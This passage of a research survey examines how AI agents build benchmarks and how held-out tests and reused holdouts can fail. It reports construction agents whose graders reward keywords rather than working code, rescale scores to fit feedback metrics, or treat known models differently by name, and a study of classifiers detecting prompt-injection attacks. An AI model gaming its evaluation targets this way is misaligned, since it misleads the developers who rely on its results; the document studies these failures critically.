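The padding can also do harm later, because tasks that give models equal scores on one set of answers may give them unequal scores on another. With 50 tasks, one answer changing from right to wrong lowers a model's average by 0.02. Zhu and colleagues consider the narrow selection a plausible cause of the drop to 0.55, but note that they cannot separate its effect from variation in the answers or sensitivity in the grading with only one run.

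DeepSeek-V4-Pro started similarly on Terminal-Bench but also changed the kind of task. Its first 114 tasks were mostly conventional programming questions that nearly every model could answer, and they ordered 8 of 21 pairs correctly. The agent then switched to asking for unusual programs, such as ones that print their own source code or work in more than one programming language, which the grader could check by running them. It also fixed a scoring error. The revised benchmark ordered 19 of 21 pairs correctly on saved answers and 14 on fresh ones, the best fresh result for calibration models on Terminal-Bench. Running the code to grade it may have helped, though the difference from the other runs is small enough to be luck.

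### Fitting the reference scale

A benchmark can also match the size of the reference scores without ranking the models any better. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 adjusted its scores with a formula of this kind:

s′ = r̄ + (σ_r/σ_s)(s − s̄)

Here s is a model's old score and s′ is its new one. The calibration models' old scores have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ_s, and their reference scores have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ_r. This rescaling is affine, meaning that it multiplies every score by the same positive factor and adds the same constant.

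On the data that supplied the four constants, the rescaled scores have zero bias and a spread ratio of 1 for any grader that gives the models different scores, even one that marks at random. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, because the factor is positive. The agent can therefore make two of the three quantities in its feedback perfect without any new evidence about the models. On fresh answers from all ten models, GPT-5.4's benchmark had a bias of +0.079 and a spread ratio of 0.20.

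DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grader rescaled each answer's score separately and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1, and clipping can change how models rank. Suppose model A scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, and model B scores 0.55 on both. A leads with an average of 0.60 to B's 0.55. Doubling every score and subtracting 0.5 gives A 1.5 and −0.1, which the grader clips to 1 and 0, while B gets 0.6 on both tasks. B then leads with an average of 0.60 to A's 0.50.

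DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark for SWE-bench Verified had a mean absolute error of 0.030 on fresh answers, the smallest of the ten, but it ordered only 18 of 42 pairs correctly. An error that small is easy to achieve when the models have similar scores. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results for many models, lists four of the candidates at 77.4% (DeepSeek V4), 76.4% (GLM-5.1), 76.2% (Kimi K2.6) and 75.0% (MiniMax-M3) on SWE-bench Verified, all run with the same agent software. A benchmark that gave each of them 76% would have a mean absolute error of 0.0075 but could not rank them. Zhu and colleagues don't report their own reference scores, which may differ from these.

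### Rewarding surface features

GPT-5.4's grader for SWE-bench Verified checked answers for task-specific keywords, signs of code and tests, and suitable length, but never tested whether the code worked. In successive rounds, the agent removed a pattern that wrongly flagged ordinary web code as a refusal, added a penalty for one pattern in answers about the React library, and adjusted the penalties for long answers. Later it added a small bonus for answers of moderate length with many keywords. Most of these changes improved agreement with the reference ranking on saved answers.

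To test the grader, Zhu and colleagues wrote answers that solved nothing. Each consisted of the task's keywords, an empty function, some words about testing, and padding, and the grader gave them high scores. Yet the benchmark correctly ordered 15 of 22 pairs that included a held-out model, which equals the best result on SWE-bench Verified. This may be because strong models mention more of the expected terms, so that counting keywords ranks them roughly in order. Keyword counts would no longer give that ranking once a developer trained a model to score well on the benchmark.

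The same construction agent's grader for Terminal-Bench barely graded some tasks. It had six scoring branches. The branch for a task on correcting a faulty function started at 0.1, then added 0.45 for enough explanatory keywords and another 0.45 for code containing "return i". For a task that asked for a program to merge overlapping intervals, the agent had written a reference answer but no scoring branch. Every non-empty answer to that task received 0.1, so all ten models scored 0.1. A code-review task had the same fault. The benchmark's spread ratio was 0.06, the lowest of the ten benchmarks.

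Other revisions repaired real faults. Claude Opus 4.7 found that every calibration model got full marks on 42 of its first 50 tasks for SWE-bench Verified. It replaced mathematics problems and puzzles with debugging tasks, added hidden tests for unusual inputs, and corrected wrong reference answers. Some of those answers were wrong because the JSON data format turns Python's tuples into lists. Accuracy on saved answers rose from 0.35 to 0.80 over eight rounds, but was 0.50 on the final fresh answers. Nobody collected fresh answers for the first version, so it is unknown whether the repairs improved accuracy on fresh answers.

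### Treating known and new models differently

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run on SWE-bench Verified shows the pattern we would expect if its benchmark had specialised to the calibration models. The benchmark ordered 14 of 20 calibration pairs correctly on fresh answers, but only 3 of 22 pairs with a held-out model. It also stretched the differences between the models to 3.9 times their reference size. The 19 errors are not independent, because a benchmark that puts two models at the bottom when they belong at the top can get all 14 of their pairs with calibration models wrong. Zhu and colleagues do not describe what this benchmark rewarded, so the cause is unknown.

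In Claude Opus 4.7's run on the same reference, the grader scored calibration models and held-out models differently. It received each model's name along with its answer. During construction, a judge model had penalized some answers that passed the program tests, and the grader stored these judgments by task and model name. When a calibration model gave a new answer, the grader could apply the judgment of its old answer. A held-out model had no stored judgments, so it kept its full program score.

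The stored judgments may have improved the held-out result for the wrong reason. They penalize only calibration models, which helps produce the right order if the held-out models are stronger than most calibration models. The benchmark gave its three held-out models equal scores, which counts as an error on each of the three pairs among them, but it ordered 15 of the other 19 pairs correctly. Its scores were on average 0.22 too high, so if the reference scores resemble Vals AI's, most models were near full marks and a few penalties could determine the ranking. Zhu and colleagues report the stored judgments but not how many pairs they affected.

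Two overlaps between the groups further weaken the test. In GPT-5.4's run on SWE-bench Verified, the service that answered under the name Kimi K2.5 was running Kimi K2.6. The agent therefore used answers from a supposedly held-out model, and was presumably trying to match them to another model's reference score. Claude Opus 4.7 was both a construction agent and a held-out model, so in its own two runs it took a test that it had written. Those runs have the highest held-out accuracy on Terminal-Bench and tie for the highest on SWE-bench Verified. An author's advantage could contribute to this, because a strong model that does well on its own test is placed correctly.

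*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an agent rewrite the software that generates a benchmark, using only two calibration models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The agent was rewarded for a large gap between the two models' scores and for a low average score. On programming tasks, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.55, but the range of scores across six held-out settings (three models, each with and without extended reasoning) grew only from 0.48 to 0.57. On mathematics, the gap shrank from 0.67 to 0.53, while the held-out range widened from 0.23 to 0.43. The gap between the calibration models was therefore a poor guide to how well the benchmark separated other models. A wider range also does not mean that the benchmark ranks models correctly, and there were no reference scores for the new tasks against which to check the ranking.

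### How far ten runs can be trusted

Zhu and colleagues ran each construction agent once on each reference benchmark and give no error bars. A second run might end quite differently. They suggest that agents better at coding and research are also better at building benchmarks, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did best overall, but the evidence is thin. Ranking ten models at random gives an average accuracy of 0.5 over all pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the highest accuracies over all pairs were 0.69 on Terminal-Bench and 0.62 on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 also came only fourth of five on Terminal-Bench, with 0.47.

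Three held-out models are also very few, and one misplaced model can change up to nine pairs. The number of held-out models a test needs depends on the claim it has to support, which is the subject of the next section.

The reference ranking itself has errors. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists error margins of 2.0 to 2.5 points for its top entries, and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% with one agent program and 78.2% with another. According to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the score of one combination of agent program and model rose by 12.1%. Even an excellent cheap benchmark would disagree with this ranking on some close pairs. These disagreements lower the accuracy one can expect on fresh answers, but they do not explain why accuracy falls from saved to fresh answers, because both comparisons use the same reference scores.

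### A search that cannot edit its grader

In EvalBuilder, the agent could change both the tasks and the grader, and its target was the exact order of seven models. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent less freedom and an easier target. The Meta researchers built coding benchmarks for five groups of the company's developers. Each task comes from a real code change in the company's records. The agent under test receives a description of the change and writes its own version, and a GPT-5.5 grader compares that version with the original.

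The construction agent mainly edits the query that selects the code changes. It can also revise the prompt and, as a last resort, the score an answer needs to pass. It may not change the grader or the expected order of the models without evidence from outside the benchmark. For four of the five groups, the calibration models formed three tiers, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle, and Opus 4.5 at the bottom. Each model's pass rate had to be at least 5 percentage points higher than that of any model in a lower tier. Models in the same tier could come in any order, so the search did not have to reproduce differences too small to measure.

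One repair contrasts with the nine-task core. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had scored too close together on one group of tasks, passing 70% and 68%. The agent changed the query to select larger code changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines. The new query replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the two models then passed 67% and 59%. Selecting tasks by size can still favour the calibration models, but it allows far fewer ways to do so than choosing tasks individually.

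Shahidi and colleagues then froze the benchmarks, drew mostly new tasks, and compared two models from another developer. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval: 1.6 to 8.9). Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Within the five developer groups, nine of the ten comparisons went in the expected direction.

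This is better evidence of transfer than most of the EvalBuilder runs provide, but on an easier question. Only one pair of models was new, and the interval covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of models. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and may have favoured its own work, although this cannot explain the difference between the two effort levels of Opus 4.7. Excluding one of the five developer groups reduces GPT-5.5's lead to 3.4 points, which is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). Human reviewers also checked every accepted benchmark.

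In the first group, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model identifier was invalid. The construction agent mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The software accepted the resulting benchmark, on which three models scored almost the same. Shahidi and colleagues withdrew the benchmark and made the pass mark the last thing the agent may change.

They also measured how often a benchmark passes by luck. They shuffled results among four sets of runs so that no true order remained, then drew random sets of 96 tasks. At most 0.22% of single draws met the ordering and difficulty requirements, and at most 1.4% of series of up to five draws contained one that did. The real agent could pass by luck more often, because it revises its query after seeing why a version failed.

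Two deliberately broken graders ordered all five pairs of models from different tiers correctly by average score. The first read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. The second saw the code and the task description but not the original change. Shahidi and colleagues' checks rejected both only because they passed nearly every answer, and the first would have met the requirements with a pass mark of exactly 94. A grader based on length alone ordered three of the five pairs correctly and failed.

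## What each kind of held-out split can show

The EvalBuilder benchmarks lost most of their accuracy on fresh answers from models the agent had already seen, so even a mild test exposed the overfitting. A better pipeline could pass that test and still fail on new tasks or new models. The table lists the main held-out tests in order of distance from the calibration set.

| What is new in the test | Claim that a pass supports | A failure the test would miss |
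|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the calibration models to the same tasks | The agreement does not depend on the particular answers saved during construction | The tasks suit lasting quirks of these models |
| New tasks from the same source | The pipeline works on more tasks of this kind, for these models | The grader relies on the source's formatting |
| Tasks from a new source | The agreement is not tied to one collection of tasks | The grader rewards length, and the stronger calibration models happen to write longer answers |
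| New models of a known family | The pipeline works on similar models from the same developers | The grader misreads the answer format of other developers' models |
| Models of new families | The pipeline works across developers, at about the same level of ability | The tasks are too easy to separate stronger models |
| Later and stronger models | The pipeline has worked on the next generation so far | The pipeline detects general progress and nothing specific to the reference |

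A pipeline that works on new tasks may still fail on new models, and vice versa. Testing held-out models on the old tasks cannot show whether the pipeline works only on those tasks. A developer who plans to run next year's models on newly written tasks needs a test in which both the models and the tasks are new.

The models in one held-out group can also differ in how closely they are related to the calibration models. Zhu and colleagues held out Kimi K2.6, the successor of a calibration model, along with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose developers had no model in the calibration set.

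Testing whether a method works on later models requires splitting the models by release date. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from other models' scores. For each of 27 target models, the researchers trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the target's own scores, and had it predict the rest. A random split would have let the program learn from later models, including the target's own successors. The researchers found that a few scores from the new model improved predictions more than adding older models did.

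When models are scarce, a researcher can leave out one family at a time and rebuild the pipeline without it. The researcher has to repeat every step that learns from data. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on eleven others and re-estimated the underlying factors for every split, because factors computed once from all the data would have included information about the held-out cases. EvalBuilder's seven calibration models come from five developers, so leaving out each developer in turn would take five construction runs of up to 16 hours each. These runs would produce five different benchmarks, and their average result would show how well the construction method transfers. It would not test a sixth benchmark built with all seven models.

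### A same-source test that misled

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared same-source and new-source tests of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some prompts contained requests for harmful content or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, and others were harmless. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt.

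Fomin scored the classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is a kind of pairwise accuracy. It equals the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the user sets the cut-off for raising an alarm.

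On ordinary held-out prompts from six of the datasets, the AUC was 0.997. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means that the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts ranked in the wrong order rose from 3 to 88 in 1,000.

The two figures cover different sets of prompts, but that explains little of the gap, since ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them, gave 0.996. More seriously, the 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, pooling them can lower the AUC even when each ranks its own prompts well. Fomin reports that the best cut-off varied widely between the classifiers. This variation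 is also a failure in practice, because a user must choose a cut-off before seeing the new data.

A likely reason for the drop is that six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the dataset. For example, it could learn to label anything resembling the business emails in the Enron collection as harmless. A second classifier, trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations, was right 89% of the time. But removing 14 internal features that looked like such shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap. Accuracy also fell on datasets with both kinds of prompt, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, though the two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples.

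The average result over left-out datasets is therefore a poor predictor of the result on a new one. When Fomin repeated the test with four language models, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On one left-out dataset, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, and the one built on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Leaving out a dataset can also be too easy a test. Fomin warns that it understates the loss in real use when the remaining datasets were made by similar methods. Zhu's benchmark predictions have the same limit. Four of the twelve benchmarks stand in for paid professional work, and when Zhu withheld one of these, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu notes that withholding all four together would be a stricter test.

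Tasks from a new source may also share a grader with the old ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares model rankings on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Rankings on two benchmarks agreed more closely if both used a judge model to mark free-form answers (regression coefficient 0.53), while a shared subject did not increase agreement (−0.06). With a finer classification of answer formats, the coefficients were 0.14 for subject and 0.28 for format. So if a pipeline keeps its judge and gives the same ranking on tasks from a new source, part of the agreement may come from the judge's biases.

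### What a handful of models can prove

Three models have 3! = 6 possible orders, so a pipeline with no skill orders them correctly one time in six. A perfect result on three held-out models therefore cannot reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance falls to one in 24 for four models and one in 120 for five. With five models, the pipeline can misorder one of the ten pairs and still reach the threshold, because only 5 of the 120 possible orders do at least that well. With ten models, ordering 33 of the 45 pairs correctly is enough, because a random order does at least that well 3.6% of the time.

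A good pipeline can also fail a small test. When ranking three models, a pipeline with a true pairwise accuracy of 0.8 gets 0.6 pairs wrong on average. It therefore produces a perfect order between 40% and 80% of the time, depending on how often its errors occur together. A perfect order is only 2.4 to 4.8 times as likely from this pipeline as from one that ranks models at random.

The ten pairs among five models are not independent trials, because pairs that share a model constrain each other. If a pipeline ranks A above B and B above C, it has also ranked A above C, so the third comparison adds no new evidence. A random ordering of five models therefore has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all ten pairs right, much higher than the 1 in 1,024 chance of ten fair coins all landing heads.

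Comparisons between held-out and calibration models can inflate the result further. With seven calibration models and three newer, stronger held-out models, there are 21 pairs of one old and one new model, and three pairs of new models. A pipeline that ranks every new model above every old one gets all 21 mixed pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy is at least 21/24, or 0.88, even if it ranks the three new models backwards. Accuracy on the three pairs of new models should therefore be reported separately, though three pairs are very little evidence.

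### Relatives count for less than their number

Models from one developer often share training data, architecture and style, so a pipeline that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the others in the same direction. Let c be the correlation between a pipeline's errors on two models of the same family, and let each family have m models. For estimating the pipeline's average error, N models are then worth about

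N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

unrelated ones. Twelve models in three families of four count as twelve if c is 0, as about 4.3 if c is 0.6, and as three if c is 1.

Models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, agreement on errors was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, other things being equal. These figures concern answers to single questions, so they make a high value of c plausible for some pipelines but do not measure it.

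Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. They also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for company. Five leading models from five developers may therefore be less varied than they appear. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, grouped models by the wrong answers they share, and a tester could use the same method to look for undisclosed links between models before choosing which to hold out.

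The grader can also be related to the models it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. If a pipeline's judge comes from one developer, the held-out set should include models from other developers.

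*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accounts for related models by resampling whole families. Its 53 models belong to 31 families. The researchers repeatedly drew families at random, with replacement, and recomputed the correlations to see how much they varied. The method needs a good number of families, because three would give only ten different samples, too few for a useful interval.

### The release-date baseline

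Even with many unrelated models, a pipeline may agree with the reference only because both follow general ability, which tends to rise with release date. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate per model. Across 757 models, the estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.880 with release date. If both quantities were normally distributed, sorting the models by release date, without testing any of them, would put about 85% of pairs in the correct order.

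Zhu calls this correlation the least informative of the checks on the capability estimate, since nearly any reasonable measure would pass it. The same applies to a new pipeline. If its scores and the reference scores each correlate at 0.88 with release date and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 with each other.

A partial correlation removes the part that the date explains. With p for the pipeline, r for the reference and d for the date, it is

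(ρ_pr − ρ_pd ρ_rd) / √((1 − ρ_pd²)(1 − ρ_rd²))

If the correlation between pipeline and reference is 0.85 and both correlations with date are 0.88, the partial correlation controlling for date is only about 0.34, so the strong agreement is mostly a shared trend over time. A simpler check is to rank the held-out models by release date and compute that ranking's pairwise accuracy on the same pairs. A claim that a pipeline transfers should rest on how far its pairwise accuracy exceeds that of the release-date ranking.

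Release date is the easiest baseline to compute, but a model's average score on other benchmarks is harder to beat. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu predicted scores on the four benchmarks of professional work for models left out of the fitting. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variance, while a plain average of each model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. Public leaderboards already supply such averages, so a new pipeline that predicts the reference no better than they do adds little, however well it transfers.

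The average does well because one general factor dominates most benchmark scores. Factor analysis explains the correlations between many tests using a few underlying quantities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applies a related method, principal component analysis, to 77 open models, and the first component explains nearly 80%. Zhu found that removing the release-date trend reduced the main factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for this drop includes zero. Models of the same age therefore still differ in general ability, so controlling for release date alone doesn't remove the problem.

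A pipeline that only matches these baselines may still measure something real, because newer models are better at most tasks. But the test is no evidence that the fitting carried over to new models, since predictions based on release dates alone would have done as well.

### Close rivals and uneven models

Held-out models are useful when the baselines rank them badly. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window, which removes most of the date trend and matches the choice a buyer faces. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether benchmarks agree on models of similar ability. For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers ranked recent models by their average standing on the other eight and kept pairs from the upper half that were within three places of each other, which left 209 comparisons. The benchmark under test was not used to choose its own pairs, so its chance errors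 could not affect the choice.

However, two models can be too close in accuracy to rank reliably. In another test in *Balance of Benchmarks*, both models in a pair answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one answer, or 0.56 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference is roughly 2.3 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the reference ranking of such a pair is nearly random.

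Holding out models with unusual strengths gives a different kind of test, because the general factor does not explain all the variation in scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning), though that analysis used 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, have a correlation of 0.04, but some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu ranked models by their answers to individual chess puzzles and found a correlation of 0.098 with the general capability estimate. A pipeline that only tracks general ability would do little better than chance at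 predicting a ranking like that.

An evaluation can also measure general ability instead of the trait it is meant to measure. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A pipeline fitted to BBQ accuracy could transfer perfectly to new models and still mainly test reasoning. General ability is harder to mistake for refusal behavior. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on answering harmless ones, so one ranking by general ability can't match both.

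The most informative pairs are those in which an older or generally weaker model beats a newer, stronger one on the reference by a clear margin, as a model specialized in programming might. Release date and average ability both predict the wrong order for such a pair. Random guessing gets the order of one pair right half the time, but with five pairs made from ten unrelated models, it gets all five right only once in 32 attempts.

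## How repeated use weakens a held-out set

A held-out set can test a pipeline only while results on that set have not influenced the pipeline. Suppose a developer tests a pipeline on three held-out models, sees a poor result, revises the grader and tests again. The revision depends on those models' answers and reference scores, even though the construction agent has never seen them.

With only three models, a developer can find the reference order in a few attempts. If four independent pipelines are worthless and each has a one-in-six chance of ordering the models correctly, there is a 52% chance that at least one will. An agent that can run the held-out models itself needs even fewer attempts, because it knows how each pipeline ranks them. Suppose the first pipeline ranks them A, B, C and gets two of the three pairs right. The reference order must then be B, A, C or A, C, B. A second pipeline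 that ranks them B, A, C will get three pairs right if the reference order is B, A, C and one if it is A, C, B, so two reported results reveal the whole order.

Larger test sets leak information more slowly. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reporting as a slow information leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, which runs a competition on abstract puzzles. By 2024, about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks. If a score is the number of tasks solved, it has 101 possible values and carries up to 6.7 bits of information. Gallego's limit for a search that receives feedback would then give no guarantee after about 42 scores. This is a worst case for a single searcher who receives every score, and it doesn't show that anyone overfitted the puzzles.

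### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the problem using data that contain nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new rows. They used half the rows as a training set and half as a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in both. The analyst then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

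Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, and the analyst can access the holdout only through it. The algorithm handles each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, as follows.

1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst could already compute that number and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
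4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise is large enough that no single holdout case has much effect on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. An analyst who can't learn about individual cases can't tailor a classifier to them. With enough independent cases, every answer is close to the true average with high probability until the budget runs out. The number of permitted questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only with its square. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, points out this quadratic limit.

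For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a maximum error of a tenth of the range and 95% confidence, the theorem's guarantee requires about 14 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used much weaker settings. In that experiment, 10,000 cases were enough to prevent overfitting on the random data, and the analyst could still find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were related to the label.

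Adding noise to the results does not protect a holdout of three models. The noise has to hide the influence of any one model, but each model makes up a third of the average, so noise that large would also hide the result.

### The Ladder

A competition's holdout can meet a weaker requirement, because the leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best entry so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this to design a simpler rule. When a team submits an entry, the software computes the entry's error on the hidden labels. If the error is lower than the team's previous best by more than a fixed step η, the software publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the software repeats the previous best, and the team learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

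Because the error lies between 0 and 1, a team can make at most about 1/η improvements. A short list of when they occurred and what was published therefore describes all the team's feedback, which limits how many different searches that feedback could have produced. Gallego's limit uses the same counting argument. For k submissions and n hidden labels, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's error can be on the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first quantity by about 1.13 and the second by ten.

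An attack by Blum and Hardt shows where the √(k/n) comes from. A participant submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the lists that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, with 400 random lists and 4,000 labels, the vote scores about 57% on the leaderboard but 50% on other data. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased under this attack. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step, counting an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error, stayed within the range expected from chance.

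They also reran a real contest from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did participants little harm, but the contest had little overfitting for it to prevent.

Two later papers found weaknesses that matter for automated search. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Parallel agents that pool their results would count as one participant's accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. With three held-out models, pairwise accuracy can only change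 in steps of a third, so the Ladder would publish almost every improvement, including those due to chance.

### Rankings that survived heavy reuse

Researchers' repeated use of popular test sets seems to have done much less harm than a determined searcher could do in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran a wide range of published classifiers on the new sets.

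Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one, but the classifiers ranked in almost the same order. The classifier that scored highest on the original ImageNet set came third on the new one, where its score and the new leader's both rounded to 72.2%.

A fall in accuracy need not come from overfitting. If L_S is the error on the old test set, L_S′ the error on the new one, and L_D and L_D′ are the errors on the full populations from which the two sets come, then

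L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the part due to fitting the old test set. The second arises if the new images are harder, and the third is sampling error, at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images. One classifier's result can't separate the first two, but comparing many classifiers helps. Later classifiers came after more years of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop more on the new images, but it dropped less. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so an increase from 90% to 95% on the old set corresponded to an increase from about 79% to 88% on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the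 easiest candidate images. The inference depends on later classifiers having been tuned more, because an adaptivity gap of the same size for every classifier would not change their ranking.

Kaggle offers a more direct test, since it keeps part of its test data for a private ranking that it reveals only when the contest ends. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and private rankings of over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

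In some competitions, however, public and private scores differed widely, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, and attributes a sharp peak in its public score to overfitting. The top ten scores were close, so a small amount of overfitting could lower a team's rank by several places.

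Blum and Hardt suggest that so much reuse did so little damage because people who use a holdout only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, 2019) offers another explanation, which is that classifiers proposed for ImageNet agree in many of their predictions, so one is less likely to outscore another by luck. Incentives probably helped too, because Kaggle awards prizes by the private ranking, and a team that overfits to the public one hurts its chances of winning.

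Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, cite both results and say they found them deeply surprising. They argue that leakage of the test data itself is the greater danger for generative models, and recommend treating an evaluation as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. They all worked at Kaggle, so they have a stake in the competitions they recommend. But their rule is relevant to evaluation pipelines, which send tasks to commercial models in every round of construction.

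### Whether this holds for automated search

Agents query held-out sets more often than people do. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt reran, teams averaged about nine usable submissions. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) allowed a coding agent about 200 experiments per run.

More questions do not necessarily mean more overfitting, however. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) used a language model to improve a program that ranks hotels in search results, and compared two versions of the search for better programs. Both selected programs on a small set of queries and then rescored the winners on about 60,000 others. In the first version, the model could edit only the formula that guides training. Scores improved steadily during the search, but on the held-out queries the best formula beat the starting one by 0.0002 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, which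 is indistinguishable from zero. In the second version, the model could also change the data features and the combination of learning methods, and about 70% of the gain remained on the held-out queries.

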